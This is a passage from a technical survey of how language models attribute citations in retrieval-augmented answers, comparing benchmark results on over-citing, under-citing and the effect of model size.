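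*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 round, for which the organizers kept the same two measures. The paper's sample answer, by the open model Qwen3 32B, cites sparingly. Nine of its 13 sentences have one citation each, and the other four have none, including a sentence about the underrepresentation of Black women in field hockey and golf.

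### Too much evidence for a fact-check

Models clearly select too many passages when they have to pick evidence before writing. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) used 100 political claims from a public dataset. Each came with a verdict, a numbered list of evidence passages (mostly single sentences), and the subset that human annotators had chosen to settle the claim. The models picked their own subset, then wrote an explanation of the verdict citing those passages.

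The models picked about one and a half to two times as many passages as the annotators, even though the prompt instructed the models to aim for the fewest sentences that still made a complete case. The annotators picked 3.16 passages on average, and the prompt's worked example cited two out of six.

| Model | Passages picked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.07 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
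| GPT-3.5 | 4.68 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 6.24 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

One of the claims was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. The annotators chose three passages, which explain that Facebook makes no such donations, that the post is a long-running type of scam, and that such posts only seem harmless. In the paper's illustration, a model chose the first two of these and three others, which say that the post had been flagged, that the Better Business Bureau had issued a statement in 2015, and that scammers may sell the page. This gives a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 2/3, close to GPT-4's averages. The three extra passages are on topic but aren't needed to refute the claim.

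Picking more passages didn't guarantee finding the right ones. Llama 2 picked the most but found fewer of the annotators' passages than GPT-4 did.

The precision figures are probably somewhat too low, because some claims have several valid sets of evidence and Xing and colleagues counted only one, chosen at random, as correct. But this can't explain why the models picked so many more passages than people.

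These results also can't show how model size affects selection. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the paper identifies its Llama 2 model as the 7B chat version in a footnote but as 70B in the table of selection scores. The same footnote lists "LLaMA2-7B" among the models that the researchers dropped for repetitive text and made-up citations. That entry could refer to the 7B base model, or the model in the tables could have been the 70B one. The version published in 2025 has the same footnote.

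Later models also over-selected on a harder version of this task. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had six models read whole AI research papers and pick out the claims and the evidence for them. Even at their best, all six had higher recall than precision on evidence. GPT-4-Turbo's precision was 0.34 and its recall 0.69. Llama 70B was the most balanced, at 0.42 and 0.49. On claims, however, GPT-4-Turbo had higher precision (0.66) than recall (0.57). Claims in a paper are usually explicit, whereas the evidence is scattered and its boundaries are less obvious.

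People also disagree about which passages to choose as evidence. When a second group of annotators re-annotated 30 of the papers, their evidence matched the first group's with an F1 of only 0.66. The best model scored 0.47 against the original annotations, so it is closer to human performance than it would be if people agreed perfectly.

The amount of evidence also depended heavily on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned 174 claim-evidence pairs when Javaji and colleagues asked for evidence for all of a paper's claims together, and 639 when they asked about one claim at a time.

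### Removing a citation and asking people to restore it

Besides choosing too many passages, models can attach them to the wrong sentences. Xing and colleagues devised a test to measure this, which they call citation masking and recovery. They take a finished explanation, pick one cited passage at random, and delete every citation to it. Annotators see the passage and the explanation, and mark each sentence that should cite the passage or say that none should. If the model placed its citations well, annotators should be able to restore them.

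The score compares the sentences the annotators marked with those where the model had cited the passage. The model's citations serve as the answer key, which reverses the usual roles. Precision is the share of the annotators' sentences where the model had also cited the passage, so low precision means that people would have cited it in places where the model did not. Recall is the share of the sentences with the model's citation that the annotators also marked, so low recall means that the model cited the passage where people would not.

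In the paper's example, the deleted citation is to the passage saying that Facebook makes no such donations. The model had cited this passage in one sentence, and the annotator marks that sentence and one other, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67.

Five people annotated each explanation. When the models picked their own evidence, the average F1 was 0.74 for GPT-4, 0.53 for GPT-3.5 and 0.49 for Llama 2. Llama 2's explanations often contained the string "[1][2][3]", copied from the formatting instructions, along with links that seemed random. GPT-4's score varied widely between claims, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Part of the shortfall may come from the prompt's instruction to cite each passage only once, since the annotators could mark as many sentences as they liked.

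On this test, over-selection seemed to do no harm. GPT-4 scored 0.74 with its own passages and 0.63 with the annotators' smaller sets, and the other two models scored about the same with either. But people checked only one passage per explanation. When Xing and colleagues had language models check every cited passage, the result reversed. With GPT-4 as the judge, all three models did better with the annotators' sets: GPT-4 scored 0.67 against 0.60, GPT-3.5 0.61 against 0.50, and Llama 2 0.50 against 0.40.

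The share of explanations in which every citation passed fell much further. For GPT-4, it fell from 31% with human-selected evidence to 9% with evidence the model selected. Much of this drop comes from there being more citations, since an explanation with five has more chances to fail than one with three. If each citation had the same independent chance of passing, going from 3.16 passages to 5.07 would alone reduce 31% to about 15%. The rest of the drop suggests that the extra passages were also harder to place correctly.

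Readers didn't clearly mind the extra material. On a 0–100 scale, they rated GPT-4's explanations more helpful when it chose its own evidence (76.3 against 66.9), and GPT-3.5's slightly less helpful (70.5 against 72.5).

### Citing facts that the question does not need

A model can also over-cite by saying more than the question asks for. *Towards Verifiable Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023) introduces KaLMA, a benchmark for this kind of open-ended answer. The models tested cite facts from Wikidata, a public database, instead of passages of text. Each fact has three parts, such as "Stephen Crane, place of birth, Newark". The benchmark has 1,085 sets of questions about people's lives, each with a list of the facts needed to answer, 6.8 on average. The prompt contains far more facts than are needed, because it includes the whole Wikidata entry on each person.

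Precision is the share of the model's citations that correctly copy a fact on the list. Recall is the share of the list that the model cited. The models include the original LLaMA and its instruction-trained versions Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 13B.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Citations per answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.9 | 49.0 | 37.2 | 11 |
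| LLaMA 7B | 7.7 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 36 |
| LLaMA 13B | 10.5 | 43.7 | 16.9 | 28 |
| Alpaca 7B | 14.9 | 19.4 | 16.8 | 9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 14.9 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 8 |

The last column, which isn't from the paper, is 6.8 times recall divided by precision. This works because these scores pool the citations from all answers. The true numbers are higher if a model cited the same needed fact more than once.

LLaMA 7B's recall is almost as high as GPT-4's, but it used over four times as many citations. Li and colleagues explain that GPT-4 tends to write shorter answers with fewer citations, while LLaMA writes long answers with many. The running times are consistent with LLaMA's longer answers. On the same type of chip, a run took 12 to 16 hours with the base LLaMA models and 6 to 8 with Alpaca and Vicuna.

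One question asks how the novelist Stephen Crane's works reflected his views on religion and the harsh realities of life, how Syracuse University influenced his writing, and which sports team he played for there. GPT-3.5's answer cites 14 facts, including his sex, his citizenship, where he was born and died, and his tuberculosis, which is listed both as a cause of death and as a medical condition. GPT-4's answer cites nine, although it also begins with his dates of birth and death.

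Most of GPT-4's extra citations were accurate. Li and colleagues also measured *alignment*, the share of citations whose fact appears in the sentence they are attached to, using the same entailment model as ALCE. GPT-4 scored 92.0 on alignment but 36.0 on precision, so in most cases it stated a fact and cited it properly, but the question didn't call for that fact. A method that checks only whether citations support their sentences would not penalize these extra citations.

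The fixed list is also imperfect. Annotators who checked a sample judged 84% of the listed facts necessary, and a biography isn't wrong to give its subject's birth date. Some of the missing citations were unavoidable because the search step found the right database entries only about three-quarters of the time. When the correct entries were supplied, GPT-3.5's recall rose from 49.0 to 57.1, but its precision barely changed, so bad search results don't explain the surplus citations.

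### What KaLMA suggests about size and training

Alignment was 47.8 for LLaMA 7B, 62.1 for LLaMA 13B, 84.5 for GPT-3.5 and 92.0 for GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that parameter count may matter a lot, but they assume the sizes of the OpenAI models (175 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 and trillions for GPT-4), and those models were also trained differently from the LLaMA models. The 14-point rise between the two LLaMA models is better evidence because they differ mainly in size. This rise is probably not an artifact of the entailment model, since human annotators who checked 100 citations from each of three models gave scores within 2.5 points of the automatic ones.

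The 13B model also had higher precision than the 7B model, though only 10.5 compared with 7.7, and its recall was 2.6 points higher. It was therefore somewhat more selective, but it still cited roughly four times as many facts as the questions needed.

Further training affected the number of citations more than size did. Alpaca 7B's recall was 19.4, less than half of LLaMA 7B's, and Vicuna 13B's was 16.8, compared with 43.7 for LLaMA 13B. Precision rose in both cases. Part of Vicuna's loss of recall came from inaccurate copying, since only 59.0% of its citations matched a fact in the prompt, compared with 71.7% for LLaMA 13B. But Alpaca copied more accurately than LLaMA 7B, and its recall fell mainly because it cited far fewer facts.

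KaLMA and ALCE define citation recall differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict ALCE's, where Vicuna 13B had far higher recall than its base model. ALCE's recall covers only the sentences that the model wrote, while KaLMA's covers a fixed list of facts, which rewards long answers with many citations. A claim that instruction training improves or harms citation recall should therefore specify which definition it uses.

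Models that cite equally often can also differ in citation quality. Alpaca cited about as many facts per answer as GPT-4, but GPT-4's precision and recall were both more than twice as high.

### More passages, lower recall

GPT-3.5 made the opposite error in an experiment by Garigliotti (2024), in *Explaining LLM-based Question Answering via the self-interpretations of a model*. He took 60 questions from QAMPARI, the set whose answers are lists, and supplied the top three, five or ten passages from a search. The prompt told the model to keep its answer concise and to cite one or more passages. Scoring compared the cited passages with those that were relevant to the question. These are the results with no worked examples and the passages in search order:

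| Passages supplied | Citation precision | Citation recall | Answer recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

GPT-3.5's citations were about as likely to be right with ten passages as with three, but it missed a larger share of the relevant passages. Recall divided by precision fell from 0.87 to 0.54, which suggests that the model went from citing nearly as many passages as were relevant to citing about half as many. The ratio is rough because the scores are averages over questions and Garigliotti doesn't report citation counts.

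He also varied the order of the passages, included one or two worked examples, and in some prompts asked the model to explain its answer. In all 27 combinations, citation recall was lower with ten passages than with three, by at least 0.14. Precision rose in 10 combinations and fell in 17, never by more than 0.12. With only 60 questions, some of these changes in precision could be due to chance.

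Answer recall, in the last column of the table, measures how many of the correct answers the model gave, and it fell along with citation recall. A model that lists only a few of an actor's films has no reason to cite the passages about the others. The instruction to be concise probably encouraged incomplete answers, since the full lists are long. Much of the under-citing may therefore result from incomplete answers, just as much of GPT-4's over-citing on KaLMA resulted from over-answering.

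ALCE's tests with extra passages showed no comparable drop, probably because ALCE doesn't penalize a model for ignoring a relevant passage. Garigliotti's scoring does, so each extra relevant passage is another one the model has to cite.

### Short answers and summaries

The studies so far differed in their prompts and scoring rules as well as their tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of the task. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer comparison. It tested 11 models on several tasks with texts of up to 48,000 tokens, counted their citations, and scored them by ALCE's definitions. Two of the tasks, answering questions from several documents and writing summaries, used passages of the same length.

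| Model | Task | Precision | Recall | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Questions | 66.9 | 55.6 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Summaries | 36.7 | 55.0 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | Questions | 57.5 | 58.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | Summaries | 34.4 | 54.3 | 22.9 |

Claude's recall was almost the same on questions and summaries, but its precision was 30 points lower on summaries. Under ALCE's rules, precision so far below recall suggests that many well-supported sentences also cited passages they didn't need. A summary sentence often condenses material from several places, and it is hard to tell which of them it depends on. On questions, Claude's precision was higher than its recall, which usually means that some sentences had no citation. GPT-4o's precision and recall were nearly equal on questions, but on summaries its precision was lower than its recall, as Claude's was.

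Whether a model cites too many or too few passages on one task is therefore a poor guide to what it will do on another. Setting a model to cite fewer passages may improve its summaries but worsen its answers to multi-hop questions, where even newer models tend to cite too few.

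## Does citation improve with parameter count within a model family?

Citation usually improves with parameter count, but the size of the gain depends on how many passages the answer needs. If it needs only one, models with about 3 billion parameters already cite that passage almost every time, so larger models can hardly do better. If it needs several, citation keeps improving up to the largest open models, with a few exceptions.

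The most detailed evidence comes from CiteControl, a benchmark with known answers and fixed lists of correct passages. Buchmann and Gurevych released it in October 2025 and later extended it to GPT-5.2. It now covers 18 models from five families.

### Citation failure and response failure

Bad citations sometimes result from a bad answer. In the earlier example about the coup in Kinshasa, Buchmann and Gurevych call the unsupported answer "1960" a *response failure*. They call a correct answer with incomplete evidence a *citation failure*. For example, if passage 2 identifies the capital and passage 4 reports the coup, a model might give the right date but cite passages 3 and 4, leaving out passage 2.

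The distinction matters when comparing model sizes because larger models also tend to give more correct answers. If a benchmark mixes the two failures, a larger model could get a higher citation score simply because more of its answers can be supported at all.

Buchmann and Gurevych therefore use *filtered recall at k*, which scores only the questions that a model answered correctly. Let $Q_m$ be the questions that model $m$ got right, $E_i$ the passages that question $i$ needs, and $C_i^{(k)}$ the first $k$ passages that the model cited. Then

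$$R_k^{f}(m) = \frac{1}{|Q_m|} \sum_{i \in Q_m} \frac{|E_i \cap C_i^{(k)}|}{|E_i|}, \qquad k = |E_i| + 1.$$

The coup question needs two passages, so only the first three citations count. A model that cites passages 3 and 4 gets one of the two and scores 1/2. The limit stops a model from scoring well by citing everything, although one wrong citation doesn't lower the score. Answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions must match the reference answer exactly, while other answers need a word-overlap F1 above 0.7.

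Each question comes with about 20 passages, and the four datasets differ in what the needed ones look like:

- **RepliQA** has questions about documents that people wrote for the dataset. One passage is needed, and it contains the answer word for word.
- **BoolQ-M** has yes/no questions. One passage is needed, but it doesn't contain the words "yes" or "no" as an answer. Invented names replace the real ones, so models can't rely on memory.
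- **MuSiQue** has multi-hop questions that need a chain of two to four Wikipedia passages.
- **NeoQA** has multiple-choice questions about fictional news articles, and each needs two articles. Some questions link facts in a chain, and others ask how much time passed between two events.

The models received three worked examples and wrote a short answer followed by passage numbers. For MuSiQue, the prompt included an instruction to cite all the paragraphs needed to verify the answer.

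### Scores by size

Filtered recall, out of 100, was as follows. The Qwen3 and GPT models reason at length before answering, and the others answer directly.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.1 | 98.6 | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
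| Phi-4-Mini (4B) | 95.4 | 97.6 | 53.5 | 63.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 99.2 | 99.4 | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 98.3 | 99.8 | 44.0 | 52.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 99.9 | 99.9 | 70.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.5 | 89.9 | 50.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94.5 | 96.1 | 40.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.0 | 99.6 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.6 | 99.7 | 69.7 | 79.7 |
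| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.6 | 99.6 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

On the two single-passage datasets, every model from 3B up scores above 95. Llama-3.2-1B scores only 41.4 on RepliQA, while the smaller Qwen3-0.6B scores 83.5. Such tests can identify very small models that cite badly, but they can't distinguish an 8B model from a 120B one.

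On MuSiQue, Qwen3's citation score rises from 40.9 at 1.7B parameters to 76.1 at 32B. Going from 1.7B to 4B adds 22 points, and the eightfold increase from 4B to 32B adds another 13. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family gains 11 points from 20B to 120B. Both GPT-OSS models use only a few billion of their parameters for each word, so the larger one needs little extra computation. On NeoQA, Qwen3 levels off at about 8B, whereas GPT-OSS still gains nine points.

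GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.2 have the highest scores on MuSiQue, but their unknown sizes make them little use for judging the effect of parameter count.

A model that always cites only the passage containing the answer gets an average recall of 50 on questions that need two passages, even though none of its answers has complete evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych also counted the correct answers with incomplete citations. The third column below, calculated from those counts, gives the share of correct MuSiQue answers with complete citations. It is accurate to about a point, except for Qwen3-0.6B, which gave very few correct answers. The last column gives recall over all 2,417 questions, including those the model got wrong.

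| Model | Answered correctly (%) | Correct answers with complete evidence (%) | Recall, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.5 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7 | 7 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4 | 17 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.6 | 11 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.1 | 15 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.7 | 3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.7 | 33 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 38 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.3 | 40 | 57.8 |
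| Qwen3-32B | 54.4 | 48 | 62.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.3 | 31 | 51.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.8 | 46 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 64.5 | 54 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6 | 70 | 80.2 |

Qwen3-1.7B fully supported only about 20 of its 718 correct answers, despite a filtered recall of 40.9. Qwen3-4B fully supported a third and Qwen3-32B almost half, so size makes a bigger difference by this count than by recall. Even GPT-5.2 left out a passage that the reader needs in three in ten of its correct answers. GPT-5.2 gave a correct and fully supported answer to 48% of all questions, and Qwen3-32B to 26%. These two percentages are probably a little low, because the word-overlap rule can reject a correct answer that uses different words.

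### Does the filter distort the comparison?

Filtering leaves each model with a different set of questions. Qwen3-0.6B scores 50.0 on MuSiQue, nine points above the 1.7B model, but based on only 1.1% of the questions, or about 27. With so few, the standard error could be almost ten points, so this score shouldn't count as an exception to the trend.

The larger samples could still be biased. If small models answer only the easy questions correctly, and the evidence for those questions is also easier to cite, then filtering for correct answers inflates small models' citation scores and hides part of the effect of size.

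Recall over all questions avoids this problem because it scores every model on the same set. It rises with each increase in model size in the Qwen3 series, from 30.5 to 62.5, and Llama-3.3-70B still scores below Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike the filtered measure, it doesn't separate wrong answers from wrong citations, but the main results are the same.

Buchmann and Gurevych also ran the same search program on the questions that each of six models had answered correctly. Since the program doesn't change, differences in its score reflect differences between the questions. On MuSiQue it scored 71.3 on Llama-3.2-1B's questions, 74.4 on Qwen3-1.7B's and 73.8 on Qwen3-32B's. The sets are about equally difficult for the program, so differences in question difficulty are unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between the two Qwen3 models.

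But what is hard for a search program may not be hard for a language model. A cleaner test would score all model sizes on the questions that they all answered correctly, but Buchmann and Gurevych don't report this. *CroissantMiner* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a different task, extracting descriptions of datasets from research papers. Four Qwen3 models filled in the same items for the same 66 papers, and their scores rose steadily from 0.376 at 4B to 0.528 at 32B.

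### Which passages the models leave out

On MuSiQue, models mostly fail by giving too few citations, though they hardly ever leave them out altogether. When Qwen3-32B's evidence was incomplete, it was 1.2 citations short on average, and 89% of the citations it gave were correct. GPT-5.2 was 1.0 short, also with 89% correct. Size changes how often models cite incomplete evidence more than it changes the error itself. Qwen3-1.7B was 1.5 citations short on average, with 90% correct.

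On the single-passage datasets, by contrast, models usually fail by citing the wrong passage. On NeoQA, they make both errors, citing too few passages and citing the wrong ones. When Qwen3-4B failed on NeoQA, it gave on average only 0.2 fewer citations than needed, but only 56% of the citations in those answers were correct.

Models that came closer to the right number of citations in their failed cases also made more mistakes. On MuSiQue, Phi-4 was an average of only 0.5 citations short, but only 73% of its citations were correct. For most models, precision also falls from the first citation to the last, which suggests that they cite the passages they are most confident about first. The GPT models' later citations, however, are about as reliable as their earlier ones.

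Citations most often omit passages early in the chain, such as passage 2 in the coup example, which is about the capital and doesn't mention the date. In MuSiQue, the last passage contains 97% of the words in the answer on average. Earlier passages contain 7% to 12%, about the same as irrelevant passages (10%), so the two are hard to tell apart using only the answer.

But the absence of the answer's words can't be the whole explanation, because most models cite almost perfectly on BoolQ-M, where the answer is just "yes" or "no". In NeoQA, when a question asks for the time between two events, neither article contains the answer, and most models cite both fairly well. When the question is a chain and one article contains the answer, they tend to miss the other. Buchmann and Gurevych infer that finding the exact answer in one passage biases models towards citing only that passage. The word counts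 fit this explanation, because the missed article shouldn't be hard to connect to the question. It contains 71% of the question's words, compared with 65% for the article with the answer.

Research on a model's internal workings doesn't yet explain this pattern. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant passage and with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs. They found that whether the model cited the passage depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared there. In a chain, however, the early passages are usually the ones that share names with the question, so matching names would favour them. CiteControl's models favour the later ones. Either something else determines which passages are cited in a chain, or matching against the answer outweighs matching against the question.

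Van Dort and Heuss also tested the model on 6,808 multi-hop questions from the HotpotQA dataset, where it cited exactly the needed passages only 0.1% of the time. The score may be low partly because they had designed the prompt for a single passage and didn't count some responses that named a source in words ("from Document 1"). In CiteControl, with three worked examples and a less strict rule about extra citations, the same model supplied complete evidence for 17% of its correct answers on MuSiQue.

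### A search program that already knows the answer

For comparison, Buchmann and Gurevych used a search program called Dragon to rank the passages by their similarity to the question plus the correct answer. Dragon scored 70.4 on MuSiQue, and only five of the 18 models did better: Phi-4, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.2. On the questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly, it scored only slightly higher than Dragon, 76.1 to 73.8.

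Dragon had two advantages over the language models. It was given the correct answer instead of having to find it, and because it ranks all the passages, it always returns the full $k$ allowed, one more than the question needs. It therefore can't make the language models' main error, which is picking too few passages, though it can still pick the wrong ones. A user who doesn't know how many passages an answer needs couldn't set $k$ this way.

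Still, the comparison suggests that small models miss evidence that much simpler programs can find. Dragon scored about 30 points more than Qwen3-1.7B on MuSiQue. It also found the first passage of a four-passage chain more often than the second, whereas the language models generally did worse on passages further back in the chain. On NeoQA, however, Dragon scored only 68.0, and every Qwen3 model from 4B up beat it. Because Dragon and the language models make different errors, Buchmann and Gurevych combined them in a method for repairing citations.

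### When the larger model does worse

Llama is the clearest exception in CiteControl. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.3-70B scored 49.1, lower than Llama-3.1-8B's 54.3, even though it has almost nine times as many parameters. The gap is unlikely to be noise. The scores are based on about 715 and 880 questions, and even if single-question scores varied as much as possible, chance would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

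The 8B model also cited better than the 70B model on summaries of government reports. An automatic judge found that the cited passages supported 59.0% of the 8B model's statements and 43.1% of the 70B model's. (On questions about scientific articles, the two were level at about 46%.) When Buchmann and Gurevych chose passages for the same summary statements by a different method, the figures were 85% for the 8B model and 87% for the 70B model. The 70B model's summaries were therefore no harder to support, and the model had failed to cite evidence that was available.

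They don't explain why. The models may differ in more than size. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 3.3 that December, and may have changed the later stages of training in between. The 70B model also answered fewer MuSiQue questions correctly than the 8B model did, so it may have performed poorly with the prompt in general. Differences in training, rather than size, probably also caused Llama 2's similar dip at 13B.

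Another exception comes from a Korean competition for answering questions about scientific literature. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MPR-CiteG*, tried four sizes of Qwen-2.5 in their second-place system. The model writes an answer and attaches citations in a later step.

| Model | Citation similarity | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.011 | 0.071 | 0.243 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.390 | 0.164 | 0.318 |
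| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.213 | 0.079 | 0.176 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.494 | 0.225 | 0.396 |

BLEU and METEOR measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The 7B model is well behind the 3B model on all three measures. Lee and colleagues blame the way its developers tuned it and a lack of Korean training data. They didn't test this directly, but another of their results gives it some support. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.267 on citation similarity, while a version with extra Korean training scored 0.479, close to the 14B model's score.

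This is weaker evidence about citation than the Llama result. The citation score measures how similar a sentence is to the title and abstract of the document it cites, and a sentence can resemble an abstract without being supported by it. The run covered only 50 questions. A larger model normally needs more time per word, but the 7B model finished slightly sooner than the 3B model (760 seconds against 793). It may have written much shorter answers, which would lower the scores for wording too.

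### Other families, and other kinds of answer

Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour the larger model. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave models ten passages for each of 3,000 questions that call for longer answers. GPT-4o then rated each statement's citations, considering all the supplied passages, not just the cited ones. These ratings correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of single statements, compared with 0.41 for ALCE's recall measure. In each cell below, the smaller model's score comes first.

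| Models | All statements that need a citation | Cited statements only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 0.800, 0.909 | 0.871, 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.663, 0.895 | 0.722, 0.913 |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 0.848, 0.898 | 0.925, 0.949 |
| Mixtral, 8×7B and 8×22B | 0.755, 0.746 | 0.827, 0.871 |

Here the 70B Llama model clearly outperforms the 8B model from the same release, so a general weakness of large Llama models is a less likely explanation for the CiteControl result.

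The larger Llama model's lead shrinks from 11 points to 5.5 when only cited statements count, so about half of it comes from leaving fewer statements uncited. The larger Mixtral model scores one point lower than the smaller one when all statements count, but four points higher when only cited statements count, because it left slightly more statements uncited (39% against 36%).

In *MAPLE*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt to have four Qwen3 models summarize clinical trials. Each model read an abstract of about 14 sentences, summarized one aspect of the trial, such as its participants or side effects, and cited the sentences it had used. The reference summaries cite only 1.44 sentences on average, so a model usually has to find just one or two.

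| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.5 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 91.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4 | 90.9 | 90.1 |

F1 rose by about four points from 4B to 32B, and the small drop after 14B isn't statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.9 and GPT-5.2 scored 87.8, so the 14B model was level with much more powerful systems. There may be little room to improve above 90, since two human annotators choosing the sentences relevant to each aspect agreed with an F1 of only 0.85, though that figure is calculated slightly differently. As on RepliQA, size makes little difference when the evidence is short and easy to find.

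Larger models also do better when the evidence includes images, according to *MCiteBench* (2025), whose tests included the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2-VL. Deciding which sentences need a citation is a separate skill. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* reports that a 1B Llama model predicted people's preferences about this no better than chance, while Llama-70B was right 61.6% of the time. The best model tested, DeepSeek, reached only 62.7%, so size seems to help very little among the largest models.

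### Model generation, reasoning and training

Models of the same size from different families often differ more than small and large models from the same family. At 8B, Ministral scores 44.0 on MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 scores 54.3 and Qwen3 scores 68.0. The 24-point gap between Ministral and Qwen3 is nearly twice what Qwen3 gained from 4B to 32B. Ministral and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025, so newer training data and methods probably account for some of the gap.

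Reasoning before answering could also explain some of the difference in citation quality. A model that works through the question step by step has already written down why each passage matters before it cites. But CiteControl can't separate this effect from differences between families, because its reasoning models all come from the Qwen3 and GPT families and its other models don't reason. Reasoning isn't essential for a high score, since Phi-4, a 14B model that answers directly, scored 75.4 on MuSiQue, ahead of Qwen3-14B and almost equal to Qwen3-32B. Reasoning also doesn't make up for a very small size, since Qwen3-1.7B scored below Llama-3.2-3B, which doesn't reason.

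To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers need to switch it on and off in the same model. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) does this for a simpler task, finding the record at a given position in a long input. With reasoning on, a Qwen model's accuracy rose from 13% to 98% and a Gemma model's from 26% to 78%. This task differs from citing evidence, and the two modes had different instructions and output length limits. Even so, changes this large within a single model make it risky to attribute to size any gap between a reasoning model and one that answers directly.

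Task-specific training can also make up for some of the difference in size. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), such training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a related task, recovering missing citations, from 49.4% to 59.8%, within four points of GPT-5.4-mini. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that small models can come close to larger systems on cited answers about scientific literature if the search suits the task, but that long inputs with a lot of irrelevant text hurt small models more than larger ones.

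## What happens when models must cite single sentences or exact quotations?

A reader can check a citation faster if it points to one sentence, or quotes the exact words, than if it points to a long passage. But short citations are harder for a model to get right, because the model has to find the right sentence rather than the right paragraph, and one sentence may contain only part of the evidence.

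In 2026, researchers measured this difficulty by splitting long documents into numbered chunks and varying only the chunk length, from 1 to 32 sentences. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on 585 prompts of four kinds: requests to summarize government reports, multi-hop questions, factual questions, and open-ended requests to chatbots. They instructed the models to make one factual claim per statement and cite only the chunks that support it.

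A Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters scored the citations. Precision was the share of cited chunks that contained some key information from the statement. Recall measured whether the cited chunks together supported the statement.

### Holding the amount of cited text constant

Longer chunks have an unfair advantage if every citation counts the same, because the judge has 16 sentences in which to find support when a model cites a 16-sentence chunk, but only one when it cites a single sentence.

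The researchers therefore compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences. A model can cite 16 sentences as eight chunks of two, four of four, two of eight or one of 16. The researchers grouped statements by whether they cited 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63 sentences, which kept the totals close across chunk sizes. In the 16–31 group, Llama-70B's statements cited an average of 19.1 sentences with two-sentence chunks and 18.2 with eight-sentence chunks.

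Not every chunk length appears in every group. A 16-sentence chunk is too long for the 8–15 group, and models rarely cite 16 separate sentences for one statement. The shortest chunks with enough data are one sentence long in the first two groups, two in the 16–31 group and four in the 32–63 group.

Each cell below gives citation F1 with the shortest chunks, then with the best chunk length, which is in brackets.

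| Sentences cited | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 0.461, 0.564 (4) | 0.507, 0.687 (4) | 0.563, 0.725 (4) | 0.508, 0.751 (4) |
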